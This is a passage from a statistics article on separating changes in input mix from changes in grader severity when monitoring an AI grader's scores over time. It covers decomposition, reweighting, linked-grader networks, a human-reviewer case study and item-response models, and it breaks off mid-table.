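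The separate changes can also be easier to detect. With 400 answers a month, each 10-point change has a standard error of about 4 points, so both would probably be distinguishable from chance. The response effect of −4 points on October's mix has a standard error of 3.3 points, so it would not be distinguishable.

### Averaging the two answers

In 1955, the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa proposed averaging the results for the two mixes. The composition effect is then the average of −8 and −12, or −10, and the response effect is the average of −4 and 0, or −2. This is the same as using a mix halfway between the two months' mixes, which is the 40/60 row in the table.

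*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) uses a more general version, the Shapley value from game theory. It averages the contribution of each change over every order in which the changes could have happened. If the mix changes first, it contributes −8 and the pass rates contribute −4. If the pass rates change first, they contribute 0 and the mix contributes −12. The averages are again −10 for the mix and −2 for the pass rates, but this method also works with more than two changes.

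Kitagawa's compromise is less suitable for a trend, because the halfway mix differs for every pair of months. Suppose that in November users go back to asking equal numbers of easy and hard questions, while the pass rates stay at 90% and 30%. The response effect is −2 from September to October and 0 from October to November, a total of −2, but comparing September directly with November gives 0. Applying one fixed mix to every month avoids this contradiction.

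Hospital statistics often use indirect standardization instead. As *Can we trust the standardized mortality ratio?* explains, the standardized mortality ratio divides a hospital's observed mortality by the mortality expected for its mix of patients. The expected mortality is calculated from average death rates for each type of patient. For the grader, October's observed pass rate is 48% and the rate expected from September's grading is 52%, so the index is 92, where 100 means no change.

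This index is a poor way to compare months with each other, because each month's index depends on that month's mix. If a later month had the same pass rates as October but 70% of its questions were easy, its observed average would be 72% and its expected average 68%. The index would rise from 92 to 106 even though the pass rate for each type of question had stayed the same.

### Regression and reweighting

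Types work well for a property like topic, but an operator may also want to adjust for a continuous one like length. In 1973, the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a regression method that can do this. Economists regularly use it to explain differences in income and health between groups, according to *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024).

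The operator fits a separate regression for each period. If *hard* is 1 for a hard question and 0 for an easy one, the pass rates in the example give

September: score = 80 − 40 × *hard*

October: score = 90 − 60 × *hard*

The average of *hard* rises from 0.5 to 0.7. At September's slope of −40, this changes the average score by −40 × 0.2 = −8 points. The rest of the change is the response effect on October's mix, which is (90 − 80) + (−60 + 40) × 0.7 = −4 points.

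In that last sum, only the total has a meaning that doesn't depend on how the operator codes the questions. The two terms can be read as a general rise in leniency of 10 points and a loss of 14 from harsher treatment of hard questions. If the operator codes easy questions as 1 instead, the same −4 becomes a general fall of 10 points and a gain of 6.

A simpler approach puts both months into one regression, with a term for difficulty and a term for the month. With equal numbers of answers in each month, ordinary least squares gives a month effect of −2.2 points. This is another weighted average of +10 and −10, with weights of 39% for easy questions and 61% for hard ones, because the regression gives more weight to types that are well represented in both months. An operator who reports the coefficient is using that mix, probably without knowing it.

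Reweighting makes the same adjustment without fitting a regression to the scores. Easy questions fell from 50% of the total to 30%, so each September answer to an easy question gets a weight of 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 0.6. Each answer to a hard question gets 0.7 ÷ 0.5, or 1.4. The weighted September average is 52%, the same as under direct standardization.

When there are many properties to adjust for, an operator can train a classifier to guess from an item's properties which month it came from. The odds that the item is from the later month are its weight. For example, if there are 100 questions from each month, and 80 of all the questions are easy, with 30 of those from October, then the odds that an easy question is from October are 30 to 50, so its weight is 0.6.

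### When a kind of input occurs in only one period

All these methods assume **common support**, meaning that every kind of input in one period also occurs in the other. Suppose the company launched a product in October, and a fifth of that month's questions were about it and had a pass rate of 28%. The other four fifths split 30/70 between easy and hard, as before, and had a pass rate of 48%. October's average is 0.8 × 48% + 0.2 × 28% = 44%.

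To calculate the response effect on October's mix, the operator needs to know what share of the new answers September's grader would have passed. That share could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the response effect can range from +2.4 to −17.6 points. The range is 20 points wide because a fifth of the questions have no counterpart, and collecting more data from the same two months won't narrow it. A regression can still produce a single figure by extrapolating from the other questions, but that figure depends on the extrapolation being right.

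Gaps also appear when an operator combines several properties. Five topics, four bands of length, six source models and three levels of difficulty make 360 types, many of which may be empty in a given month. *Direct risk standardisation* found this problem in a comparison of 146 English hospitals. Every hospital had no patients with some combinations of characteristics, so the usable weights often added up to less than 0.8 instead of 1. The choice of remedy affected the rankings. Two of the eight worst hospitals under the conventional method were not among the worst 40 under the paper's alternative.

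Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare the periods only where they overlap. They construct a shared distribution, a mix that gives the most weight to kinds of input that are common in both periods. If a kind of input has share *p* in one period and *q* in the other, its weight is proportional to

*pq* / (*p* + *q*)

An input that is missing from either period gets a weight of zero. Cai and colleagues developed the method for prediction models that make more errors in a new setting, but an operator can use it for a grader by putting the score where they put the error. With the new product included, the shared mix is 38% easy and 62% hard, and the 16-point fall divides into three steps:

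| Step | Average moves from | to | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| September's mix → shared mix, at September's pass rates | 60.0% | 55.2% | −4.8 |
| September's → October's pass rates, on the shared mix | 55.2% | 52.8% | −2.4 |
| Shared mix → October's mix, at October's pass rates | 52.8% | 44.0% | −8.8 |

The middle row is the response effect. The other two rows are composition effects, and Cai and colleagues caution that the division between them can be somewhat arbitrary. The new product affects only the bottom row.

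In practice, they train a classifier to tell the periods apart, then give the most weight to items it can't confidently assign to a period. They report that their conclusions did not depend much on exactly how they defined the shared mix. But the −2.4 describes only that mix, so it excludes the new product, whose scores may be the ones the operator most needs to check.

### Unmeasured differences within a type

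Adjustment also assumes that the items within each type are comparable between periods. Suppose the hard questions were of two kinds, difficult ones with a pass rate of 50% and very difficult ones with a pass rate of 20%. In September, two thirds of them were merely difficult, which gives the 40% in the table. In October, two thirds were very difficult, which gives 30%.

The mix of easy questions could have changed in a similar way. At first, two thirds of them could have been of a type with a 70% pass rate and one third of a type with a 100% pass rate, with those shares later reversed. The combined pass rate for easy questions would then rise from 80% to 90%. The pass rate for each of the four finer types stays the same, so the whole 12-point fall is a composition effect. An operator who had recorded only "easy" and "hard" would wrongly conclude that the grader had changed.

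Cai and colleagues created a case of this kind with real data. They trained a model on 2018 census data from West Virginia to predict whether people had jobs. It was right for 70% of people there but only 61% in Maryland. They had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and tends to be higher in Maryland. Their method attributed much of the drop to a change in how people's characteristics relate to employment. When they retrained the model with education included, still using only West Virginia data, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

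The unmeasured difference can also be in answer quality, so the response effect measures a grader change only if answers within each type stayed equally good. Recording more about the questions would not show whether they did. Zhang and Esposito's interview study has a similar limit, since applicants may have differed between batches in ways nobody recorded.

*Evaluating non-randomised intervention studies* tested four adjustment strategies on medical studies that compared patients with earlier or concurrent groups, and none adequately removed the bias.

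### The constant risk fallacy

Adjustment can even introduce a bias that the raw comparison didn't have. Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues (2009), in *Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios*, illustrate this with two imaginary hospitals. Each has 7,000 patients, equally ill and equally well treated, and 1,500 deaths. Hospital A records patients' other illnesses correctly, but hospital B leaves many of them out.

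B's patients therefore look healthier than they are. A model based on the recorded illnesses predicts 1,500 deaths at A but 743 at B. A's standardized mortality ratio is 100 and B's is 202, so B appears twice as deadly. The raw death counts would have correctly shown that the hospitals were equal.

Mohammed and colleagues call the underlying mistake the **constant risk fallacy**, Jon Nicholl's term for assuming that a recorded characteristic indicates the same risk everywhere. Incomplete records are one cause, but it can occur even when the records are accurate. For example, emergency patients are usually very ill, so the model predicts more deaths among them. If one hospital also admits people with minor injuries as emergencies, the model predicts too many deaths there, and the hospital looks better than it is.

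The same thing can happen if a model labels the difficulty of the questions and someone updates that model. Suppose nothing else changes between two months, each with 50 easy and 50 hard questions and pass rates of 80% and 40%. In the second month, the updated labeler calls 20 of the hard questions easy:

| | Labeled easy | Passed | Labeled hard | Passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old labeler | 50 | 40 | 50 | 20 | 60% |
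| Updated labeler | 70 | 48 | 30 | 12 | 60% |

At the old pass rates, a mix of 70% easy and 30% hard should average 68%. The observed average is 60%, so the adjustment gives a response effect of −8 points. The unadjusted comparison, 60% against 60%, correctly showed no change.

The risk is greatest when the grader supplies the labels. In the extreme case, an operator counts a question as hard whenever the grader fails the answer. The pass rate is always 100% on easy questions and 0% on hard ones. If the grader becomes stricter, the adjustment will attribute the whole fall in the overall pass rate to harder questions.

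### How much damage the fallacy does

Mohammed and colleagues used data from four English hospitals to test whether the risk factors in an established adjustment had the same relation to mortality in each. The relation was the same for sex and deprivation but not for emergency admission, which raised the odds of death by 38% to 355% more than the model allowed, depending on the hospital and year. The hospitals' admission practices also differed, with the share of emergency patients who went home the same day ranging from 10.4% to 20.4%.

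Aylin, Bottle and Jarman, from the unit that developed the adjustment, replied in *Monitoring mortality* (2009). They accepted that poor recording affects the ratios but argued that the size of the effect is what matters, and they called the two-hospital example extreme and artificial.

Later evidence suggests a moderate effect. Jacques, Fotheringham and colleagues (2013), in *Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?*, cite an analysis in which leaving out comorbidity, the patients' other illnesses, changed the ratio by more than 5 points in only 16% of hospital trusts. Their own study compares periods, as a grader's operator would, and found that adjusted mortality fell by 24% over five years. The share of patients with recorded comorbidities rose from 26% to 35% over the same period, and they thought better recording was a more likely reason than sicker patients. When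 they left comorbidity out of the model, the fall in mortality was 18%, so adjusting for it probably exaggerated the improvement but did not create most of it.

An operator can make the same check by running the adjustment with and without each doubtful variable. If leaving a variable out changes the response effect a lot, the conclusion depends on whether that variable meant the same thing in both periods.

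Mohammed and colleagues recommend testing for an interaction, which here would mean that the variable relates to the score differently in each period. But a change in the grader can also produce an interaction, as in the September and October example, where the gap between easy and hard questions grew from 40 to 60 points. Mohammed and colleagues note that no statistical method can separate the possible explanations, so somebody has to investigate how people recorded the variable.

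They also suggest asking, for any variable, whether the same patient would have had a different value at another hospital. For a grader, the equivalent question is whether the same item would have had a different label in the other period.

### What to adjust for with an AI grader

Many operators can record the topic, length, source model (the model that wrote the answer) and difficulty of an item. The safest way to measure each one differs:

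| Property | Safer measurement | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | One frozen classifier labels the items from both periods | An updated classifier moves the boundaries between topics |
| Length | The same word-counting program for both periods | A change in answer length may be part of a change in quality |
| Source model | Exact version from the system's logs | The provider changes the model behind the name |
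| Difficulty | Human ratings made without seeing the period or the score | Ratings from the grader change when the grader does |

Raw measurements are generally safer to adjust for than labels. *Index Blood Tests and National Early Warning Scores within 24 Hours* makes this argument for hospitals. Two identical stroke patients could get different diagnoses, one of stroke and the other of fainting, but their blood test results would not usually differ. The paper therefore adjusts for the test results and leaves out the diagnoses.

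Word counts are similarly hard to relabel, but whether to adjust for answer length depends on the question. Suppose an update makes the chatbot give fuller answers that deserve their higher scores. An operator who wants to know whether the chatbot improved should not adjust for length, because that would remove part of the improvement. The operator has good reason to compare answers of similar length when checking whether the grader changed, although those answers may still differ in quality.

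The source model matters because a grader may favor answers from its own model family. If the share of those answers rises, the average score can rise even if neither the grader nor the source models have changed.

### The Skewed Score framework

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI systems, have combined several of these adjustments in one regression framework. In *Skewed Score*, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) model each score as the result of a hidden quantity, φ:

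φ = overall level + grader + source model + item + grader-by-item interaction

The grader term measures leniency, and the source-model term shows which models get better scores. The item term shows which questions tend to get higher scores from all graders, and the grader-item interaction shows whether a grader is unusually strict or lenient on particular questions. Other versions of the statistical model include answer length, or an interaction between grader and source model that can reveal whether a grader favors its own model family.

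A set of cutpoints divides the scale of φ into the marks that a grader can give. For a cutpoint *c* at the top of the range for a given mark, the model is

log-odds of that mark or lower = *c* − φ

Suppose the cutpoint between 6 and 7 is 0.5 and an answer has a φ of 1.5. The log-odds of a 6 or lower are −1, so the answer has a 73% chance of getting at least a 7. If a new grader lowers φ by 0.8, the chance falls to 55%. The model estimates the cutpoints from the data, so going from 5 to 6 can take more or less improvement than going from 9 to 10.

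The framework is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each term. It can also model graders as members of a group, such as human or AI graders. This helps when a grader has few scores, because it pulls that grader's estimate towards the group's average.

Dubois and colleagues demonstrate the framework only on simulated data, so their examples show how to use it but aren't evidence of how real graders behave. In their examples with numerical scores, a human and an AI grader score the same 100 answers, so differences between the answers can't explain the difference between the graders. An operator may not have scores for the same answers from both of the graders being compared.

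If one grader scored all of September's answers and another scored all of October's, the same regression would still run, but the grader term would include any change in quality that the other terms didn't capture.

Averaging effects on the hidden scale can also mislead. In the September and October example, the log-odds of a pass rose by 0.81 on easy questions and fell by 0.44 on hard ones. The simple average is a rise of 0.18, which suggests a slightly more lenient grader, but the pass rate on an even mix stayed at 60%. Dubois and colleagues note that the units of φ are arbitrary and suggest simulating scores from the model to see what an effect means in practice. An operator who does this for a stated mix gets the response effects in points.

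They also describe a test for differences too small to matter, in which coefficients between −0.18 and 0.18 count as practically zero. Their coding makes the coefficient half the difference between two graders, so the coefficient would be about 0.09 here. With enough data, the operator could declare the graders equivalent even though the pass rate on each type had moved by 10 points. To avoid this mistake, the operator needs to include an interaction between grader and difficulty in the regression and look at it as well as at the average.

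### Finding the inputs where scores changed

An operator may not know in advance which types to compare. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called SHIFT that searches for them. In the paper's example, a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital is 85% accurate in one hospital and 83% accurate in another, but the difference could be much larger for some group of patients.

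The operator chooses the smallest group and the smallest change worth detecting. SHIFT then tests whether any group of at least that size has become worse by more than that amount. It runs separate tests for a change in the mix and a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes. When scores replace errors, these two changes correspond to composition and response effects within a group. In the September and October example, the overall response effect is 0 on an even mix, but a test for falling scores could still flag the hard questions. SHIFT tests only one direction, so an operator would have to run it again with the signs reversed to find the easy questions, where scores rose.

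If SHIFT finds an affected group, it tests whether a change in one or a few variables could explain the result. It keeps a variable as a possible explanation unless the data contradict it. With little data, it may therefore keep many variables that had nothing to do with the change, and Singh and colleagues leave it to a human expert to identify the real cause.

Feng and colleagues measure how the change in performance varies between kinds of input and estimate how much of that variation each variable explains. Because the calculation squares the changes, a rise of 10 points and a fall of 10 points don't cancel out. The method also gives confidence intervals, which matter when the operator has few items from the new period.

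Dividing a change between related variables requires some knowledge of what causes what. Zhang and colleagues give a mathematical example in which two different causal processes produce the same difference in performance but have different correct explanations. Suppose the share of legal questions and the average length of questions both rise. The scores alone can't show which of two explanations is right. If legal questions are simply longer, the topic is the cause. If a new upload feature attracts people with long documents, many of them contracts, the feature caused both increases.

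An operator who still has some of the old answers can use these methods to decide what to rescore. If the search flags hard legal questions, the current grader can rescore a random sample of September's answers to those questions.

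## Linking periods through overlapping graders

Overlapping graders can sometimes show whether scores fell because the grader is stricter or because answers of the same kind got worse, even if every item is new. If two graders score random samples of the same batch, comparing their scores shows how much they differ in severity. An unchanged grader's scores on two batches show the change between them.

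### The additive model

The usual model extends the earlier formula, quality plus leniency, to several graders and batches:

score = batch level − grader severity + noise

The batch level is the average quality of the items in a batch. The noise covers whatever is particular to one item or one act of scoring. Each grader's severity is the same in every batch. Averaging over a batch gives

batch average = batch level − (A's share × A's severity + B's share × B's severity + …) + average noise

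A's share is the fraction of the batch that grader A scored. The bracket with its minus sign is the **roster term**. It changes when a new grader joins or the shares change.

Suppose three graders score a chatbot's answers from 0 to 100. Graders who share a month score equal numbers of answers, chosen at random.

| | March | April | May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 70 | 74 | – |
| Grader B | – | 64 | 66 |
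| Grader C | – | – | 71 |
| Raw average | 70 | 69 | 68.5 |
| Level on A's scale | 70 | 74 | 76 |

A's average rose by 4 points from March to April. In April, B graded comparable answers 10 points lower than A did, so B is 10 points stricter. B's average rose by 2 points from April to May, which puts May at 76 on A's scale, although A graded nothing that month. The chatbot improved by 6 points while the raw average fell by 1.5. On B's scale, every month's score would be 10 points lower, but the changes would be the same.

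### Connected and disconnected networks

You can see which comparisons are possible by drawing a dot for each grader and each month, and a line from each grader to every month whose answers it scored. The network is **connected** if you can follow lines from any dot to any other. In the example, the route from March to May runs through grader A, April and grader B.

Now suppose B had started a month later:

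| | March | April | May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 70 | 74 | – |
| Grader B | – | – | 66 |
| Grader C | – | – | 71 |

The network is now in two pieces, one with A, March and April and the other with B, C and May. The scores show that the chatbot improved by 4 points from March to April and that B is 5 points stricter than C, but they don't show what happened between April and May. If B is as strict as A, the chatbot got 8 points worse, but if B is 10 points stricter, it improved by 2. More scores of the same kind can't settle the question, as with the constant added to quality and subtracted from leniency earlier. Many regression programs drop a redundant variable and print an estimate anyway, so an operator should first check that the network is connected.

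Economists use the same model to separate the effects of workers from those of firms, and the effects of students from those of teachers. In *Fixed-Effect Regressions on Network Data*, Jochmans and Weidner (2016) explain that each disconnected piece of the network needs its own reference point, and that analysts usually keep only the largest piece. They also show that a connected network can still give poor estimates if removing a few links would split it.

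Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and each average in the first table comes from 100 answers, so its standard error is 2 points. The estimated change from March to May combines four of those averages, so its standard error is 4 points. If A had also graded May, we could estimate the change from A's two averages alone, with a standard error of 2.8 points. If B had graded only ten answers in April, the network would still be connected, but the standard error would be about 7 points, which is larger than the improvement.

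Jochmans and Weidner found a weak network of this kind among elementary school teachers in North Carolina. In a simple model, the usual standard errors were on average about 40% too small, and the teachers appeared to differ more than they did. An operator whose many graders each score only a few batches could make the same mistakes.

The problem disappears if every grader scores everything, because the roster term is then the same for every group being compared. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), four people graded proposals from different teams, and the average score each grader gave ranged from 3.05 to 5.36. Adjusting for severity left the comparison between teams unchanged because all four had graded every submission.

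### Job interviews graded by people

Zhang and Esposito apply the additive model to Zara, the interviewing agent of the recruiting firm micro1. Human graders watched 2,611 recordings in 14 batches from March to August 2026 and completed a checklist with nine criteria, such as latency (how long the agent takes to respond) and conversation structure. The main index is the average of the nine scores.

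Esposito is micro1's chief economist (Tech Policy Press, *Mark Esposito*). Zhang coauthored *No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) with Esposito and the firm's chief executive, which argues that demand for human evaluation will persist as models improve. The firm has an interest in showing both that its agent improved and that human evaluation is useful, so the adjustment deserves a close look.

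Reviewer A scored every batch and worked alone until 21 May. Reviewer B then joined and scored roughly half of each batch. Reviewer C scored 47 recordings in one batch. Batch alone explained 1.4% of the variation in the index, while batch and reviewer together explained 16.2%.

B was the stricter of the two, by the 0.79 standard deviations mentioned earlier. On 9 May, A scored every recording, so the roster term on A's scale was zero. On 10 August, B scored 112 of 260 recordings, or 43%, which made the roster term −0.43 × 0.79, or −0.34. Over those three months, the raw average rose by only 0.13 standard deviations, while the adjusted level rose by 0.48. (The figures don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

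The paper's monthly trends tell the same story:

| Scores used | Change per month, in standard deviations | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All reviewers, unadjusted | 0.002 | 0.027 |
| All reviewers, adjusted for severity | 0.102 | 0.021 |
| Reviewer A only | 0.124 | 0.023 |

A scored every batch, so A's scores alone could show the trend, and B's scores added little precision. The model matters more when no grader covers the whole period.

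Adjustment can also make the agent's improvement look smaller. B was stricter on the index but flagged fewer critical failures, such as lost data or a dropped session. The raw rate of critical failures fell by 1.2 percentage points a month, but the adjusted rate fell by only 0.8, a drop that could be chance. Reviewers also scored their overall impression from 1 to 10. The paper's text reports a decline in A's scores, but its table shows a small rise that could also be chance. The evidence of improvement therefore comes from the checklist rather than from the reviewers' overall impressions.

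### If reviewers receive different interviews

The comparison between A and B assumes that the difficulty of an interview didn't affect who scored it. Suppose half the interviews are easy and score 90, the other half are hard and score 70, and the reviewers are equally strict. A works alone at first and averages 80. B then joins and takes all the hard interviews. The raw average correctly stays at 80, but A now averages 90 and B averages 70. The model would estimate that B is 20 points stricter and that the agent has improved by 10 points.

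Zhang and Esposito treat the trend in A's scores as an indirect check on this assumption. But in this example, A's average rises only because A no longer gets the hard interviews, so the check would not detect the problem.

The individual criteria provide better evidence. B and A agreed about freezes and about whether sound and picture were in sync. If B had received worse recordings, B would probably have reported more of these faults and more critical failures. So uneven assignment probably doesn't explain most of the gap, but it could explain part of it. For example, B may have received more calls from places with slow connections, which could affect latency without causing many freezes.

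Random assignment would make such a bias unlikely. It would be easy to arrange, since the software that distributes recordings could choose the reviewer.

### Different severity by batch and criterion

B scored below A in all nine batches they shared, but the gap ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations. If the true gap were constant, chance would produce this much variation only about 1.5% of the time, so Zhang and Esposito treat constant severity as an approximation.

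The approximation is good enough for the overall trend. The gap in the 10 August batch was 0.68, and using that instead of 0.79 would reduce the rise since 9 May by only about 0.05. The approximation is less suitable for judging a single batch. When B scores 43% of the recordings, changing the gap from one end of its observed range to the other would shift the batch level by 0.16, almost as much as the 0.20 change around the largest software release.

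The gap varied much more between criteria. B was 1.40 standard deviations stricter than A on latency but only 0.13 stricter on conversation structure. The reviewers differed most on matters of degree, such as whether a pause is too long. Zhang and Esposito therefore estimate a separate severity for each criterion.

Suppose an operator instead added 0.79 to all of B's scores. B's latency scores would still be 0.61 too low, and B's structure scores would be 0.66 too high. With B scoring half of each batch, latency would appear to worsen and structure to improve, each by about 0.3, when B joined. Engineers might then spend time on a latency problem that didn't exist.

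### If the applicants changed

The adjusted level reflects both the agent and the people it interviewed. Software and engineering roles rose from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May. The share of applicants who came through referrals fell from 79% for jobs posted in April to 44% for jobs posted in August. The recordings contain no information about the job or the applicant, so Zhang and Esposito could not standardize the mix of jobs and applicants.

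The smoothed index rose by 0.53 standard deviations between March and August. For a 10-point increase in software roles to cause all of that rise, software interviews would have to score 5.3 standard deviations higher than the others, which is implausible. For the 35-point fall in referrals to cause it, the scores of referrals and other applicants would have to differ by about 1.5 standard deviations, which is large. These changes could still account for part of the rise, as could others, such as changes in applicants' devices or internet connections.

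Zhang and Esposito point out that the engineers had worked on the criteria that improved. However, the largest jump, 0.34 standard deviations, came between the batches of 21 May and 1 June, seven weeks after the last release. They suggest a delayed effect, an unrecorded change to the agent or a change in the applicants. The jump also came soon after B joined, so a change in how the reviewers divided the work, or in A's own standards, could also explain it.

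### When every grader changes together

Suppose A and B both get used to the agent's pauses and become 0.3 standard deviations more lenient between May and August. The gap between them stays the same, but both averages rise by 0.3. Because the model holds severity constant, it attributes that rise to the agent. Adding more reviewers doesn't help if their standards change in the same way. A connected network can't reveal this **common drift**, because every path from May to August goes through a grader whose standards have changed.

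Having A rescore a random sample of the March recordings in August, without seeing the old scores, would test whether A's standards had drifted. Evidence that doesn't depend on the reviewers can also help. Zhang and Esposito used support tickets, which applicants file when something goes wrong. They compared interview-related tickets with tickets about other technical issues, since a change in how the firm records tickets would probably affect both.

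From 5 May to 17 September, the ratio of interview tickets to technical tickets fell by about 10% a month, and the number of interview tickets per interview fell by about 7% a month. Both ratios fell because technical tickets and interviews became more common, while the number of interview tickets did not fall. A change in the reviewers' standards could not have caused either decline, so the tickets make it less likely that common drift explains the whole improvement.

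The tickets can't show how much of the improvement drift might explain, because a 10% fall in a ratio of complaints can't be converted into standard deviations on a checklist. The ticket record also starts in May, so it can't confirm any improvement in March and April. New kinds of applicants may also be more or less willing to complain. Zhang and Esposito compared the periods before and after five different dates, and both the tickets and the index showed improvement each time. But both series moved fairly steadily in one direction, so the other four comparisons add little to the first.

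### Does the method carry over to AI graders?

Zhang and Esposito state that "a judge version is a rater", meaning that an operator can treat each version of an AI grader like another human reviewer. They can't test this claim with their data, which contain no AI graders.

Other studies support the claim about severity. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that AI graders apply systematically different score levels. On four sets of English essays, Sunkavalli found that the average scores of 11 AI graders were spread over 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained people differed by about 1%. After adjusting for the larger number of AI graders, the AI spread was still 8 to 15 times the human one. Changing the AI grader can therefore produce a large roster term.

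AI graders can also need a separate severity for each criterion. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine AI models answer questions about hateful comments on social media. Questions about respect and insult were spaced similarly on the human and AI scales. But compared with people, the models required more extreme comments before they reported dehumanization, violence or calls for genocide.

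AI graders make some of the assumptions easier to meet. Software can assign items at random, and several graders can score the same item at little cost. A downloaded model with a fixed prompt and settings also doesn't gradually change its standards the way a person might.

Other assumptions are harder to meet. A provider can change a hosted model without changing its name, so what looks like one grader covering two periods may be two. A new version may also reorder the items or give most of them the same score, as Gemma and Mistral did, and adjusting for severity can't fix either problem. Severity may also depend on the kind of input. The severity of Sunkavalli's graders relative to people differed between the Portuguese and English essays by between −0.84 and +0.42 standard deviations, although the two collections also differed in genre and marking scheme.

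Operators often replace an AI grader all at once, so that, for example, the old version scores everything until Friday and the new one scores everything from Monday. The two versions then share no batch, and the network of graders splits in two at the change. Human reviewers are more likely to overlap by accident, because a new reviewer usually joins an existing team.

### Running two versions side by side

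An operator can create the overlap by having the old and new versions both score a random share of new inputs before retiring the old one. Suppose the old version scores all the answers in October and November, and the new version also scores a random 200 of the November answers. The new version takes over in December.

| | October | November | December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 70 | 72 | – |
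| New version | – | 64 | 66 |
| Reported average without adjustment | 70 | 72 | 66 |
| Level on the old version's scale | 70 | 72 | 74 |

The new version is 8 points stricter, so 66 in December corresponds to 74 on the old scale. Without the overlap, an improvement of 2 points from November would have looked like a fall of 6.

Both versions should score the same answers, as in the paired design described earlier. If the differences between their scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the mean difference across 200 shared answers has a standard error of 0.7 points.

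To avoid the rescore trap, the operator needs to choose the shared answers at random before seeing any scores. The sample should also cover at least one normal cycle of traffic, such as a full week if weekend users ask different questions.

The operator should first check that the two versions rank the answers similarly and that the gap is about the same for each criterion and each common type of input. If not, the operator may need to use separate corrections or regrade the old answers.

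Any error in the correction affects every later comparison with the old scores, and grading more answers in December doesn't reduce it. These errors build up over several upgrades. If four corrections have independent errors, each with a standard error of 0.7 points, the comparison with the original scale has a standard error of 1.4 points. An operator can limit this by having a fixed open-weight grader score a random sample every month. That grader links all the periods directly, as reviewer A does, but it has to remain suitable for grading the new inputs.

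A second, fixed grader also helps when a hosted model may have changed without notice. The operator can treat the hosted model before and after the suspected date as two separate graders and use the fixed grader to link them. If the fixed grader's average stays at 70 while the hosted model's falls from 72 to 65 on the same batches, the hosted model has probably become about 7 points stricter.

If the old version is no longer available, the new one can rescore a random sample of October's stored answers, which links the new version to October in the network. This works only if the operator kept all the input the old version received when it graded those answers.

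Running two versions of the grader side by side doesn't reveal a change that affects both. If an edit to their shared prompt makes both 5 points stricter, the gap between them stays at 8 points and the chatbot appears to have become worse. The operator can find the cause by having one version score the same old answers with both the old and new prompts.

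## Item-response models of graders and items

In the additive model, a grader who is 10 points stricter scores every item 10 points lower. This can't hold near the ends of the scale, because an answer that scores 5 out of 100 can't lose 10 points. **Item-response models** avoid the problem by describing the probability of each score instead of the score itself. Psychologists developed them for exams, to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. With graders, they can separate the quality of an item from the severity of whoever scored it.

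### From severity to a probability

The simplest item-response model, the Rasch model, handles pass/fail verdicts:

log-odds of a pass = quality − severity

The odds of a pass are the chance of a pass divided by the chance of a fail. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds and are measured in logits.

With a grader of severity 0, an item of quality 1 has log-odds of passing of 1, or a pass probability of 0.73. A grader of severity 0.5 lowers the log-odds to 0.5 and the probability to 0.62. But an item of quality 0.5 also has a pass probability of 0.62 with the first grader, so we can't tell a stricter grader from worse items using the model alone.

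Suppose the old version of a grader passes 73% of September's answers and the new version passes 62% of October's. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that all the answers within a month are equally good. Either of these extra sets of scores would settle the question:

| Extra scores | If the new version is stricter | If October's answers are worse |
|---|---|---|
| New version on September's answers | 62% | 73% |
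| Old version on October's answers | 73% | 62% |

The top row relies on shared items and the bottom row on a shared grader. As with the additive model, the network of graders and items has to be connected.

To fit the model, the operator enters each version of the AI grader as a separate grader with its own severity. If both versions are entered under one name, the model estimates a single severity for them and attributes the whole change in scores to quality. Sunkavalli entered all 12 essay graders separately, including both versions in each pair.

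The operator also has to choose a zero for the scale, such as the old version's severity. Sunkavalli used the human scores. Using the average of the AI graders instead didn't change their order or the distance between the strictest and the most lenient, so a comparison between versions doesn't depend on this choice.

### Several criteria and several marks

The **many-facet Rasch model** extends the idea to graders who give a range of marks on several criteria:

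log-odds of mark *k* rather than mark *k* − 1 = item quality − criterion difficulty − grader severity − threshold *k*

A criterion is difficult if high marks on it are rare for items of a given quality, whoever does the grading. Each threshold measures how hard it is to move up from one mark to the next. Like the cutpoints described earlier, the thresholds don't have to be equally spaced.

Suppose the marks are 0, 1 and 2, the thresholds are −1 and 1, the criterion has difficulty 0 and the item has quality 1. With a grader of severity 0, the log-odds of a mark of 1 rather than 0 are 2, and the log-odds of a mark of 2 rather than 1 are 0.

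| Grader severity | Chance of 0 | Chance of 1 | Chance of 2 | Average mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 47% | 47% | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 55% | 33% | 1.21 |

A criterion that was 0.5 logits harder would have the same effect as the stricter grader. The model can separate the two effects if several graders score several criteria, because a stricter grader gives lower marks on every criterion, while a harder criterion gets lower marks from every grader.

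The thresholds also show whether a grader uses the scale as intended. They should rise from each mark to the next. If a threshold is lower than the one before it, the mark between them is never the most likely, whatever the item's quality. In a study of hateful comments, Sachdeva and Boudol found that the AI graders' thresholds followed no general order for the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide. The graders still agreed well with one another on violence, so agreement alone does not show that all five points of a scale work as intended. The usual remedy is to merge marks, as the original dataset's creators did when human graders had the same problem with the genocide question.

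### Graders that separate items more or less sharply

In the Rasch model, an extra logit of quality raises the log-odds of a higher mark by the same amount for every grader. The **graded response model** drops this restriction by adding a discrimination parameter:

log-odds of mark *k* or higher = discrimination × (quality − threshold *k*)

Each grader has its own discrimination and thresholds. A stricter grader has higher thresholds, and a grader with low discrimination gives weak and strong items similar marks. The table gives pass probabilities for three items:

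| Grader | Quality −1 | Quality 0 | Quality 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (discrimination 1, threshold 0) | 27% | 50% | 73% | 50% |
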